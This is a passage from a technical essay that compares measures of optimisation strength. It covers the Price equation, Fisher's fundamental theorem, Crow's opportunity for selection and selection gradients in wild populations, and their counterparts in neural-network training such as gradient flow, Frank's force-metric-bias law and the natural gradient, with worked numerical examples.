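In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that react more strongly when rare answers become much more common. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps rewards finite for a class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as 1/*t*³. In their experiments, it also kept the proxy reward closer to the gold reward than KL divergence did. The choice of divergence can reverse which of two models is closer to the base model. The model that gives extreme answers 1 time in 100 is 0.22 bits from the base model by KL divergence and 16.6 bits by Rényi divergence of order 2. For the model that gives even more extreme answers 1 time in 100,000, the figures are 0.0004 and 26.6 bits.

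## Selection in populations: the Price equation and Fisher's theorem

Best-of-*n* sampling makes good answers more common without creating any new ones. Natural selection changes how common inherited types are in a population in much the same way, and biologists have exact equations for how fast this happens. These equations use the variance in fitness, where fitness is the expected number of offspring or copies a type leaves. If this variance measured the strength of selection in organisms as different as bacteria and beetles, it might serve as a model for comparing other optimising systems.

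### The Price equation

George Price published his equation in the early 1970s. According to *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023), he wanted to understand how altruism evolves, but the equation applies to any trait with a numerical value.

Suppose type *i* makes up a share *q*ᵢ of the population, each of its members leaves *w*ᵢ offspring on average, and *z*ᵢ is its average value of some trait, such as body length. Mean fitness *w̄* is the sum of *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ over all types. The offspring of type *i* then make up this share of the next generation:

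*q*ᵢ′ = *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *w̄*

Offspring may differ from their parents, on average by Δ*z*ᵢ. The change in the mean of the trait is therefore

Δ*z̄* = Σ *q*ᵢ′(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) − Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ = Σ (*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ + Σ *q*ᵢ′Δ*z*ᵢ

The difference *q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ equals *q*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w̄*)/*w̄*. Substituting this turns the sum of (*q*ᵢ′ − *q*ᵢ)*z*ᵢ into a covariance, which is positive when types with more offspring also tend to have higher values of the trait. The result is the Price equation:

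Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + Σ *q*ᵢ′Δ*z*ᵢ

The covariance part is the selection term, and the rest is the transmission term. Suppose two types of beetle are equally common. One is 10 millimetres long and leaves 1 offspring, and the other is 14 millimetres long and leaves 3. Mean fitness is 2 and the covariance is 2 millimetres, so selection raises the mean length by 2/2 = 1 millimetre, from 12 to 13. If poor food makes every offspring 1 millimetre shorter than its parent, the transmission term is −1 and the mean length stays at 12.

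The equation holds for any population because it only rearranges the definitions. It doesn't require that length caused the difference in offspring, and it takes Δ*z*ᵢ as given instead of predicting it. *Universal constraints on selection strength in lineage trees* (2020) therefore recommends using it to separate the effect of selection from that of the environment, not to forecast either.

### Fitness as the trait

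Fisher's theorem follows if the trait is fitness itself and every offspring has the same fitness as its parent. The transmission term is then zero, and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance:

gain in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

The two types of beetle have a mean fitness of 2 and a variance in fitness of 1, so the theorem predicts a gain of 0.5. Counting the offspring confirms this. The fitter type makes up three quarters of the next generation, so mean fitness is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5. The variance has fallen to 0.75, so mean fitness rises by only 0.3 in the following generation. As the less fit type disappears, the variance approaches 0 and mean fitness approaches 3.

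Mutation can cancel the gain. If a third of the fitter type's offspring are mutants of the less fit type, the two types are again equally common in the next generation and mean fitness returns to 2. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies the same equations to lineages of AI programs and finds that a rise in mean fitness is guaranteed only if mutation rates are very low.

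The gain can also disappear without any mutation. Suppose the less fit beetles are helpers, which raise every beetle's number of offspring at a cost to themselves, and the fitter ones only accept help. Selection reduces the helpers' share from a half to a quarter. If each beetle then leaves 0.8 fewer offspring because there is less help, the fitnesses fall to 0.2 and 2.2. The selection term is still +0.5, but the transmission term is −0.8, so mean fitness falls from 2 to 1.7.

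With relative fitness, the cancellation is always exact. Relative fitness is a type's number of offspring divided by the population's average, so its mean is 1 in every generation. The beetles start with relative fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5. Selection alone would raise the mean to 1.25, but the population's average number of offspring also rises, so the beetles' relative fitnesses fall to 0.4 and 1.2. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) gives the general rule that the environmental term equals minus the variance in relative fitness.

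Frank (2015), in *d'Alembert's direct and inertial forces acting on populations*, compares this to sitting in an accelerating car. The seat pushes the passenger forward, yet the passenger doesn't move relative to the car. In his view, Fisher wanted to isolate the push, much as physicists separate the forces on a body from the effects of a moving frame of reference. Similarly, a real selective force can leave a measure of success unchanged, so anyone who reports a gain in fitness has to specify what the fitness is relative to.

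### What Fisher meant

Ronald Fisher's theorem, published in 1930, equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. He worked in continuous time, where fitness is a growth rate and is not divided by its mean. He compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, but few readers could follow his derivation. Baez's slides on *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* quote Price's complaint about "contradictions between different passages about the same point".

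Because a variance can't be negative, many readers took the theorem to mean that a population's mean fitness can never fall. The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a climb through an adaptive landscape, in which height represents mean fitness. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), he developed this picture to support his own theory of evolution. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that early commentators read Fisher's result as support for Wright's landscape, although Fisher vigorously rejected that reading. In 1941, Fisher constructed an example in which an evolving population's mean fitness falls.

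Price proposed in 1972 that the theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. To calculate this part, one first works out the average effect of each gene variant, which is roughly how much an individual's fitness would change, on average, with one more copy of it. One then asks how much mean fitness would change if the variants' frequencies changed as they actually did but their average effects stayed the same. On this reading, Fisher's theorem is exactly true. For separate generations, it becomes

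partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance / mean fitness

The additive genetic variance is the variance in the fitnesses predicted by adding up the average effects of each individual's gene variants. In sexual species, this can be much smaller than the total variance. Suppose a gene has two equally common variants. Individuals with one copy of each leave 2 offspring, and those with two copies of the same variant leave 1. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have a similar advantage, because it protects them against malaria. With random mating, half of the population has one copy of each variant, so mean fitness is 1.5 and the total variance is 0.25.

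Neither variant is better than the other on average, so their frequencies don't change. Random mating restores the original mix of individuals, and mean fitness stays at 1.5. If offspring were exact copies of their parents, mean fitness would rise to 1.67. The additive variance is zero, so the theorem correctly gives a partial change of zero.

### Whether selection maximises anything

Warren Ewens, who introduced Price's reading to most population geneticists, agreed that the theorem was true but concluded that it "does not provide the substantial biological statement that Fisher claimed" (quoted in Baez 2021, *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*). Frank, by contrast, treats the partial change as the effect of natural selection.

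So does Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. He argues that selection works without foresight, so its immediate effect can't include changes in what genes do after their frequencies have changed. He also considers a population with no differences in fitness whose members switch to self-fertilisation. Individuals with one copy of each variant then become half as common every year, which can change the mean of a trait such as height even though no selection has taken place. A measure of selection must be zero in this case, and the additive part of the change is zero.

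Birch replies that selection itself often changes the average effects, because they depend on how common the gene variants are. One could restrict the theorem to selection in a constant "genic environment", in which the average effects don't change, but this would exclude the cases where they depend on gene frequencies, since selection then changes that environment. The restricted theorem would show only that selection raises mean fitness when it has no such side effects, which biologists already knew.

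Grafen has a good case that the theorem isolates what selection does at a given moment, but Birch is right that a series of positive immediate effects needn't add up to an improvement. In the beetle example, selection favours non-helpers every generation. This contributes positively to mean fitness, but the loss of help reduces mean fitness by more.

Mean fitness does rise reliably in some simple models. Birch lists the conditions for one family of these, in which a single gene affects only survival, mating is random and each genotype has a fixed fitness. If any of these conditions fails, mean fitness may not rise. Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that it can fall when two genes are involved, and a 1967 model by Sacks has a stable equilibrium at which fitness is at a minimum. Ecologists often make a different claim, that each organism behaves as if it were maximising its own fitness. Birch accepts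 that this can hold even when mean fitness is low, since each organism may be responding as well as possible to the others. But this claim also requires conditions that theory alone can't guarantee.

Fisher's theorem gives the size of selection's push towards fitness as measured at a given moment, and that push can change what counts as fit. The theorem therefore doesn't show that populations move up an ordering by mean fitness, which Dovetail's definition of an optimising system would require.

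### Speed of change instead of improvement

John Baez, a mathematician, keeps the variance in Fisher's theorem and replaces the gain in fitness with the speed at which the population changes. In continuous time, if *f*ᵢ is the growth rate of type *i* and *f̄* the average growth rate, the type's share *p*ᵢ changes at the rate

*p*ᵢ × (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

This is the replicator equation, by which a type becomes more common only if it grows faster than average. To measure the speed of the whole distribution, Baez uses the Fisher information metric, which is based on a concept that Fisher himself introduced in 1922. It gives the squared speed as

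Σ (rate of change of *p*ᵢ)² / *p*ᵢ

Dividing by *p*ᵢ gives more weight to changes in rare types. Substituting the replicator equation into this formula cancels one factor of *p*ᵢ and leaves Σ *p*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)², the variance in fitness. The variance is therefore the *squared* speed, as the theorem in Baez's paper states, although the abstract omits the square. For example, if two equally common types have growth rates of 1 and 3, one share rises and the other falls, each at a rate of 0.5. The squared speed is 0.25/0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1, which is also the variance.

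The metric is closely related to KL divergence. After a short time *t*, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is about ½ × variance × *t*² nats. For the two types above, it is about 0.005 nats at *t* = 0.1. Baez describes this loosely as the rate at which the population updates its information.

The theorem holds even if the growth rates depend on how common each type is. Baez's slides give the example of side-blotched lizards, whose males come in three colours. Orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange, as in rock, paper, scissors. In a model of this contest, each colour's share of the population can keep changing forever, and mean fitness doesn't always increase. Yudkowsky excluded this kind of cycle from optimisation because it doesn't follow a consistent ordering, but Baez's theorem still applies to it. Baez says that variance in fitness causes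 change, though not necessarily progress.

The theorem is so general that it has little to do with biology. It holds for any set of positive quantities whose rates of change depend only on their current values, if each quantity's "fitness" is defined as its rate of change divided by its size. It would hold for the balances of several bank accounts, for example. High variance in fitness is therefore not evidence that anything is being optimised.

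### Distance that doesn't depend on the unit

Adding up speed over time gives the distance a population travels. If the growth rates are constant, this distance does not depend on the unit of fitness. The shares at time *t* are then proportional to

*p*ᵢ × exp(*f*ᵢ*t*)

Suppose the two types start out equally common, with growth rates of 1 and 3, and the faster one reaches a share of three quarters. This takes 0.549 units of time, and mean fitness rises from 2 to 2.5. Frank shows that distances in this metric become ordinary distances, up to a factor of two, when the coordinates are the square roots of the shares. These coordinates place every population on a sphere of radius 1. The starting and final populations are 15 degrees (0.262 radians) apart on this sphere, and doubling that angle gives a distance of 0.524.

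If we multiply both growth rates by 10, the population goes through the same series of distributions ten times as fast. Mean fitness now rises by 5 instead of 0.5, but the distance is still 0.524. Adding a constant to both growth rates doesn't change the distance either. With constant growth rates, the starting and final distributions determine the whole path, even with more than two types, so every such population that goes from one to the other travels the same distance.

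For constant growth rates, the gain in mean fitness multiplied by the time taken exactly equals the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old plus that of the old from the new. In the example, the gain of 0.5 takes 0.549 units of time, so the product is 0.275 nats, or 0.40 bits. The two divergences are 0.19 and 0.21 bits. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) argues that this symmetric form of KL divergence is the more basic quantity, and that the variance in fitness just happens to be equivalent to it. It interprets the divergence as information that the population acquires about its environment.

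The formula for the shares is the same as for exponential tilting, the idealised form of reinforcement learning that Aouad and colleagues tested, with reward in place of the growth rate and the strength of the tilt in place of time. The relation therefore also applies to a tilted language model. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, a tilt one tenth as strong produces the same change in the model's answers. The gain in reward is then ten times as large, but the two divergences are unchanged.

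Distance also adds up along a path, however finely the path is divided, whereas Garrabrant's measure almost vanishes when an evaluator scores an improvement in many small steps. But distance, like KL divergence, does not distinguish gains from losses, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions. If the environment changes and selection returns the population to equal shares, the population travels another 0.524, although by the original growth rates it has lost everything it gained.

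The distance also barely distinguishes between very rare starting points. It approaches 3.08 if a type grows from one in a thousand to nearly the whole population, and 3.14 if the type starts at one in a million. The tail-probability measure would give about 10 bits in the first case and 20 in the second.

### The zero of fitness

Fitness seems easier to compare across populations than utility, because an animal without offspring has a fitness of zero whatever anyone prefers. But it can't be observed directly, as weight or colour can. The biologist Günter Wagner argued in 2010 that fitness can't be defined or measured apart from the theory of natural selection, because the number matters only as part of a model that predicts or explains evolution. Huttegger, Rubin and Zollman apply this idea in *Invariance and Symmetry in Evolutionary Dynamics* (2019) by asking which changes to the fitness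 numbers leave a model's predictions intact.

Whether rescaling or shifting fitness values changes the outcome depends on the model. In the replicator equation, only differences from the average matter, so growth rates of 11 and 13 have the same effect on the shares as growth rates of 1 and 3. Multiplying the growth rates by a constant changes how fast the population evolves but not the path it takes. Another common version of the equation divides by mean fitness. In that version, multiplying fitness by a constant changes nothing, but adding a constant can alter the path. If the added constant is negative and large enough, mean fitness becomes negative and the equation predicts that the fitter type will decline.

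Numbers of offspring behave as in the second version. If the beetles leave 11 and 13 offspring instead of 1 and 3, the fitter type makes up 54% of the next generation instead of 75%. The two ways of measuring fitness are compatible because the growth rate over one generation is the logarithm of the number of offspring, so multiplying every number of offspring by ten adds the same constant to every growth rate. But people who compare fitnesses have to keep track of which measure they are using. *Interpretations arising from Wrightian and Malthusian fitness under strong frequency dependent selection* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2013) discusses an experiment whose interpretation changes with this choice. *Deconstructing empirical fitness seascapes across scales of granularity* uses growth rates or logarithms because its statistics are based on differences in fitness.

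Because numbers of offspring have a true zero, their variance divided by their squared mean has no unit. The geneticist James Crow introduced this index in 1958, and biologists call it the opportunity for selection. It equals the proportional gain in mean fitness that Fisher's theorem predicts when offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. These are its values for two equally common types:

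| Fitness of the two types | Mean | Variance | Gain in mean fitness | Crow's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 100 | 5 | 1/4 |
| 11 and 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.08 | 1/144 |

Multiplying both fitnesses by ten has no effect on the index, but adding ten to both reduces it from 1/4 to 1/144. This is correct for beetles, because 11 and 13 offspring are proportionally closer than 1 and 3. For a repair agent, utilities of 1 and 3 can describe the same preferences as utilities of 11 and 13, so the index could be either 1/4 or 1/144. The index is therefore not well defined for an objective without a natural zero. Dividing by the squared standard deviation instead of the squared mean would remove the need for a zero, but the result would be 1 for every system whose outcomes vary.

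Even for fitness, the index depends on the period over which biologists count descendants. If the two types keep leaving 1 and 3 offspring per parent, they have 1 and 9 descendants per original parent after two generations, and the index rises from 0.25 to 0.64. Biologists comparing two species must therefore decide whether to compare them per generation or per year.

The index can also be high when there is no selection. If a storm kills half of a population at random and each survivor leaves 2 offspring, the mean is 1 and the variance is 1, so the index is 1. Survival did not depend on any inherited trait, so the next generation will be no better at surviving storms. Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004), in *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection*, therefore describe Crow's index as the greatest possible response to selection. The actual response depends on the additive genetic variance.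 Doulcier and colleagues (2020) add the condition that the environment must not change irreversibly between the measurements.

### How strong selection is in nature

Biologists more often want to know how strongly selection acts on a particular trait, such as beak length. They usually estimate a selection gradient, the slope of relative fitness against the trait. If birds have 5% more offspring, relative to the average bird, for each additional millimetre of beak, the gradient is 0.05 per millimetre. This can't be compared with a gradient per gram of body weight.

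Multiplying the gradient by either the trait's standard deviation or its mean removes the unit. If beaks average 20 millimetres with a standard deviation of 2, and the gradient is 0.05 per millimetre, the results are 0.1 and 1. Selection on the same birds therefore looks ten times stronger when the gradient is scaled by the mean.

Two reviews of selection in wild populations reached nearly opposite conclusions using different scales. In *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (2001), Kingsolver and colleagues collected more than 2,500 estimates from 63 studies. They measured traits in standard deviations, found a median strength of 0.16, and concluded that strong directional selection was uncommon. Hereford and colleagues instead measured traits relative to their means, and found 38 studies with the necessary data. For the 340 estimates that allowed for the effects of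 other traits, the median was 0.54, so doubling a typical trait would raise fitness by 54%.

They prefer the mean partly because it gives a benchmark. The mean-standardised gradient of fitness itself is always 1, so a gradient of 0.54 is about half as strong as selection on fitness. Standard deviations give no such benchmark, and they also mix the strength of selection with how much the population varies. In an example from the paper, two populations face the same gradient of 0.1, but one has more genetic variation. Measured in standard deviations, the strength of selection is 0.45 in that population and 0.39 in the other, although selection acts on both in the same way. Matsumura, Arlinghaus and Dieckmann (2012), in *Standardizing Selection Strengths to Study Selection in the Wild*, also consider standard deviations less suitable for comparing wild populations.

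However, standardising by the mean works only if the trait has a true zero. Hereford and colleagues had to leave out flowering dates, because the zero of a calendar is arbitrary. Using the mean also distorts comparisons between populations, because selection on size looks weaker in the one with smaller animals even when both face the same gradient. Hereford and colleagues concede that no simple standardisation suits every purpose and recommend using more than one. Their estimates ranked similarly under the two methods, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

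Standard deviations are still used. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* took estimates in these units from 2,720 populations for its simulations. It divided the estimates by their 99.5th percentile to set the maximum at 1, so the scale depends on which extreme estimates the sample includes.

Hereford and colleagues also have doubts about their median. They ignored whether selection favoured larger or smaller values of a trait, which inflates the estimates because measurement error in either direction makes a trait under no selection look selected. Correcting for this reduced the median to 0.31, which is still very high. They doubt that a population could sustain selection of that strength on even 50 separate traits. Biologists may have studied mainly traits on which they expected strong selection, or published mainly the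 strong results. Good conditions may also have made some animals both larger and more fertile, even if size had no effect on fertility. A better choice of unit wouldn't correct any of these errors.

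## Gradient training: squared gradients in place of variance

Under Fisher's theorem, selection cannot raise the fitness of a population whose members are identical, because the variance in fitness is zero. A neural network in training is a single set of weights, so it amounts to a population of one. Training turns networks with random weights into strong chess players and programmers, even though the theorem, applied literally, implies that they would never improve. If the theorem has a counterpart for training, another quantity must take the place of the variance.

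### How fast the loss falls

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight downhill in proportion to its slope:

change in weights = −*η* × ∇*L*

Here *L* is the loss, ∇*L* its gradient and *η* the learning rate, or step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights move continuously at the rate −∇*L*. Each weight then changes the loss at a rate equal to its slope times its own speed, which is minus the slope squared. Adding this up over all the weights gives

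rate at which the loss falls = |∇*L*|²

Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient. If a network has two weights with slopes of 3 and 4, its loss falls at a rate of 9 + 16 = 25. Like a variance, the squared length can't be negative, so the loss never rises. In gradient descent with a small step size *η*, each step lowers the loss by about *η*|∇*L*|².

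An imagined population connects this result to Fisher's theorem. Suppose we scatter many copies of the network in a small round cloud around its actual weights, so that each weight varies independently with variance *s*². Let performance be minus the loss. Across such a small cloud the loss is practically a straight slope, so a copy's performance differs from the average by the sum of its displacements, each multiplied by the slope in that direction. The variance of this sum is

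variance in performance ≈ *s*² × |∇*L*|²

If each copy multiplies at a rate equal to its performance, then by Fisher's theorem selection raises mean performance at a rate equal to the variance in performance. The learning rate therefore corresponds to *s*², the variance of the copies' weights. For a network with a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*²/2, the slope at *w* = 2 is 2. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the weight to 1.98 and lowers the loss by 0.0398. A cloud of copies around *w* = 2 whose weights have a variance of 0.01 has a variance in performance of about 0.04.

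The two processes soon diverge, because selection uses up the variance while an engineer can keep the learning rate constant. If the cloud starts normally distributed, its variance halves in 100 units of time, and its average weight falls from 2 to 1. In 100 steps, gradient descent brings the weight down to 0.73. After 1,000, the population's average is still 0.18, while the network's weight is within 0.0001 of the minimum. Mutation could replenish the population's variance, but then the mutation rate would also affect the speed.

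*Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* (2024) interprets a classifier with *N* weights as a weighted ensemble of *N* simpler classifiers, called experts, which places the population inside a single network. In the "lazy" regime, where training barely moves the weights from their starting values, the experts stay fixed and only their shares in the ensemble change. Updating these shares by Bayes's rule is equivalent to a scaled and projected form of stochastic gradient descent. Fisher's variance can then refer to an actual population, because Bayes's rule multiplies each expert's share by how well it predicted the data, much as selection multiplies each type's share by its fitness. Outside the lazy regime, however, the experts also improve during training. In the Price equation, that improvement would count as transmission, so selection among experts would explain only part of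 what the network learns.

### Side effects of training

The same reasoning predicts how any other property of a network changes. Under gradient flow, a property *x* changes at the rate

ntcov(*x*, performance)

The neural tangent covariance of two properties is the sum, over all weights, of the product of their slopes with respect to each weight. It takes the place of the covariance between trait and fitness in the Price equation. The neural tangent covariance of performance with itself is |∇*L*|².

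Suppose a repair agent has two weights. Raising the first by one unit improves performance by 3 and makes the agent's explanations 1 word longer. Raising the second improves performance by 1 and makes the explanations 5 words shorter. The neural tangent covariance is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−5) = −2, so training shortens the explanations by 2 words per unit of time, although the loss doesn't include their length. Selection on one trait changes correlated traits in a similar way.

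In a second example, an agent already drinks juice when it is close to some, and is learning to approach juice it sees. Let *f* be how often it sees juice and *a* the probability that it then approaches. If its reward is *f* × *a*, gradient flow raises *a* at the rate *f* × ntcov(*a*, *a*). The second factor, the neural tangent variance of *a*, measures how sensitive the behaviour is to the weights. An agent that sees juice twice as often therefore learns twice as fast from the same starting point.

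In the simplest case, a single weight sets the logarithm of the odds of approaching. The slope of *a* is then *a*(1 − *a*), which is also the ordinary variance of an event with probability *a*, and the neural tangent variance is the square of this slope. It is 0.0625 for an agent that approaches half the time and about 0.0001 for one that approaches once in a hundred times, so the second agent learns over 600 times more slowly. If the neural tangent variance were proportional to the ordinary variance, the second agent would learn only about 25 times more slowly.

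A population does follow the uncorrected formula. If a share *a* of the animals approach juice, and this raises their growth rate by 1, that share rises at the rate *a*(1 − *a*) under the replicator equation. Selection and training have equations of the same form here, but a rare behaviour spreads through the population about a hundred times faster than the network learns it.

Research on very wide networks uses the neural tangent kernel, which is closely related to the neural tangent covariance. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) defines the kernel as the neural tangent covariance of a network's outputs for two different inputs. It measures how much training on one input affects the output for the other. Suppose the loss is the squared error, the output for one training picture is 2 too low, and the kernel between that picture and a new one is 0.5. Training on the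 training picture then raises the output for the new one at a rate of 1.

### Frank's force–metric–bias law

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts natural selection and the training of networks into one formula:

Δ*θ* = **M***f* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* is a list of parameters, which are traits in biology and weights in a network. The force *f* is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, and the metric **M** is a matrix that converts the force into a change in the parameters. The bias *b* covers systematic changes that don't come from the current force, and *ξ* is random noise.

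Frank starts from the Price equation, whose selection term is the covariance of relative fitness with a trait. A covariance equals a regression slope multiplied by a variance. The two types of beetle in the last section were 10 and 14 millimetres long, with relative fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5. The slope of fitness against length is 0.25 per millimetre, and the variance in length is 4 square millimetres. Their product is 1 millimetre, the same change as before. With several traits, the slopes form the list *f*, and the covariance matrix **M** replaces the variance. A similar regression turns the transmission term into the bias, and Frank adds the noise at the end.

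To first order, the gain in performance from the force is *f* · **M***f*, the slopes multiplied by the movement they cause. For the beetles, this is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, which is the variance in their relative fitness. (If fitness isn't a straight-line function of the traits, the formula gives only the part of the variance that the regression explains.) For gradient descent, **M** multiplies every slope by *η*, so the gain is *η*|∇*L*|². Fisher's variance and the squared gradient are therefore the same expression with different metrics.

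The harder step is from a population to a single network. As a population narrows to a point, the regression slopes become gradients, but the covariances shrink to zero. Frank replaces them with another matrix, on the grounds that the size and direction of an update depend on **M** and not on where **M** came from. That is correct mathematics, but it doesn't derive a network's learning rate from any variation. Either an engineer chooses the metric or an algorithm calculates it from something else:

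| Process | Metric | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariances of the traits | Bias from transmission |
| Gradient descent | One step size for all weights | None |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | One step size for all weights | Noise from sampling the data |
| Polyak's momentum method | One step size for all weights | Bias from past steps |
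| Adam | Smaller steps where gradients are large or noisy | Bias from past steps |

Curvature is how fast the slope changes. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so it takes long steps where the surface is nearly straight and short ones where it bends sharply. For the loss *w*²/2, the curvature is 1 everywhere, and one step from *w* = 2 reaches the minimum. Frank shows that multiplying the force by the inverse curvature gives the greatest first-order gain for a fixed step length, if the curvature determines how length is measured. SGD estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch. Adam, a standard algorithm for training large networks, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. The first average supplies momentum and the second sets the size of each weight's steps.

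Frank also discusses CMA-ES, a search algorithm that is closer to natural selection because it samples a cloud of candidate solutions. It adjusts the cloud's covariances to suit the curvature and keeps them from collapsing, so it avoids the loss of variance that slowed the population in the earlier example.

Frank claims that the law is a universal mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis, but concedes that, as first derived, it is "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls it "taxonomic rather than generative" because it sorts the parts of an algorithm without identifying a fitness landscape or mode of reproduction that would produce them. It also doesn't show whether an algorithm can faithfully simulate evolution. According to Grimmer, Adam can't do so unless its momentum term is altered. Grimmer's strongest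 criticism is that Frank adds the noise without deriving it from genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies.

The criticism is justified, because any update fits the law if the bias is defined as the difference between the actual update and **M***f*. Even an algorithm that reverses every gradient step, and so makes the network worse, fits the law with a bias of −2**M***f*. The law is still useful for comparing algorithms part by part, but fitting it is no evidence that an algorithm improves anything.

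Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, traces the common structure to an even simpler identity. If two quantities *b* and *x* both change, the change in their product is

*b* × (change in *x*) + (new *x*) × (change in *b*)

Fisher's theorem uses this split, with *x* as the frequencies of the gene variants and *b* as their average effects. Economists split differences in pay between groups in the same way. Suppose one group averages 12 years of education and earns $3,000 for each year of it, while another averages 14 years and earns $2,500 for each. The second group's average income is $1,000 lower. Its two extra years of education add $6,000 at the first group's rate, and earning $500 less for each of its 14 years subtracts $7,000.

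Backpropagation, the method for calculating a network's gradient, applies the same rule to infinitely small changes, one layer at a time. Frank stresses that the split is purely descriptive until someone adds assumptions about what causes what. The identity also can't be expected to supply a common unit, because it holds equally well for dollars, offspring and loss.

### Identical networks with different rates

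For the loss *w*²/2, the squared gradient at *w* = 2 is 4. If we measure the weight in units ten times larger, its new value *v* is 0.2 and the loss is 50*v*². The slope is then 20 and the squared gradient is 400. The network and its loss are unchanged, but gradient flow in the new units halves the loss a hundred times faster.

Agreeing on a unit for weights wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 2, it doubles every input, and it does the same with weights of 0.1 and 20. If the loss rises by 1 for each rise of 1 in the product of the weights, the slope for each weight equals the other weight. The squared gradient is 1 + 4 = 5 for the first pair and 0.01 + 400 = 400.01 for the second. The second network therefore improves about 80 times faster than the first, even though both give the same answer to every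 input.

With several weights, the choice of units also affects the direction of movement. If two weights have slopes of 3 and 4, gradient flow moves the second weight 4 units for every 3 the first moves. If we measure the second weight in units ten times larger, its slope becomes 40, and it moves 40 of the new units, or 400 of the old ones, for every 3 the first moves. Changing the unit of one weight can therefore send a network along a different path, whereas changing the unit of growth rates in the replicator equation only changes how fast a population follows the same path.

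*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) explains that the direction of steepest ascent always depends on how one measures distance. The ordinary gradient uses distances between lists of weights, which depend on how someone chose to write the model down. In principle, any rule for measuring distance (a metric) can give consistent results. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) notes that gradient descent would also be unaffected by a change of parameters if programmers converted its metric along with the weights. In the first example, they would divide the squared slope of 400 by 100 and get 4 again. But someone still has to decide which set of weights was the original one.

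### The natural gradient and what it requires

The natural gradient does not require that decision, because it measures distance between a network's predictions instead of between its weights. It uses the Fisher information metric, which Baez applied to the shares of types in a population. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) describes how to calculate this metric for a network. One takes the slope of the logarithm of each predicted probability with respect to each weight, multiplies these slopes in pairs, and averages the products over the inputs and over the answers that the network itself would give. These averages form a matrix, and the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of that matrix.

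Suppose the network with one weight predicts that a measurement will be normally distributed around *w* with a variance of 1. The Fisher information about the weight is 1 in the original units and 100 in units ten times larger. Under natural gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared slope divided by the Fisher information, which is 4/1 = 4 in the original units and 400/100 = 4 in the larger ones.

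The natural gradient also speeds up learning in the agent that rarely approaches juice. The Fisher information about its weight is *a*(1 − *a*). Dividing *a*²(1 − *a*)² by this gives *a*(1 − *a*), the same rate as for the population. In this simple case, natural gradient flow and natural selection follow the same equation.

However, the method needs a probability distribution. A language model provides one because it gives a probability to every possible next word, but a program that only outputs a chess move does not. Frank notes that an update to a single list of parameters has no intrinsic distribution over alternatives. He suggests inventing one that makes better-performing parameters exponentially more probable, and admits that the choice is arbitrary. Even for a language model, the metric depends on which inputs one averages over, so averaging over chess positions would measure distance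 differently from averaging over faulty programs.

The Fisher matrix also has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Practical methods therefore use approximations, such as K-FAC, that lose part of the invariance. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* notes that K-FAC is invariant only under a limited class of changes to the parameters. Newton's method, as usually programmed, is unaffected by changes of unit but is affected by nonlinear changes.

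Even with the exact Fisher matrix, the result of a finite step depends on the choice of parameters. According to *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018), two equivalent networks with different parameters remain equivalent only to first order after a natural gradient step. Suppose the agent approaches juice half the time, and one version stores the log-odds of approaching while another stores the probability. With a step size of 0.1, both versions reach a probability of about 52.5%. With a step size of 4, the first reaches 98% and the second reaches 150%, which is impossible.

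When many settings of the weights give the same predictions, as with the two networks that double their input, the Fisher matrix has no ordinary inverse. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) shows that, with a standard substitute for the inverse, the change in the model's predictions does not depend on how one writes the model, although the movement of the weights still does. The loss would therefore fall equally fast for the two doubling networks.

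The rate at which a loss falls under natural gradient flow still depends on the unit of loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the rate by 100. This matters less for a language model trained to predict text, because its loss is normally an average of −log *p*, measured in bits or nats. A reward for winning games or repairing faults has no such unit, so the rate depends on the arbitrary scale of utility.

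### Steps of finite size

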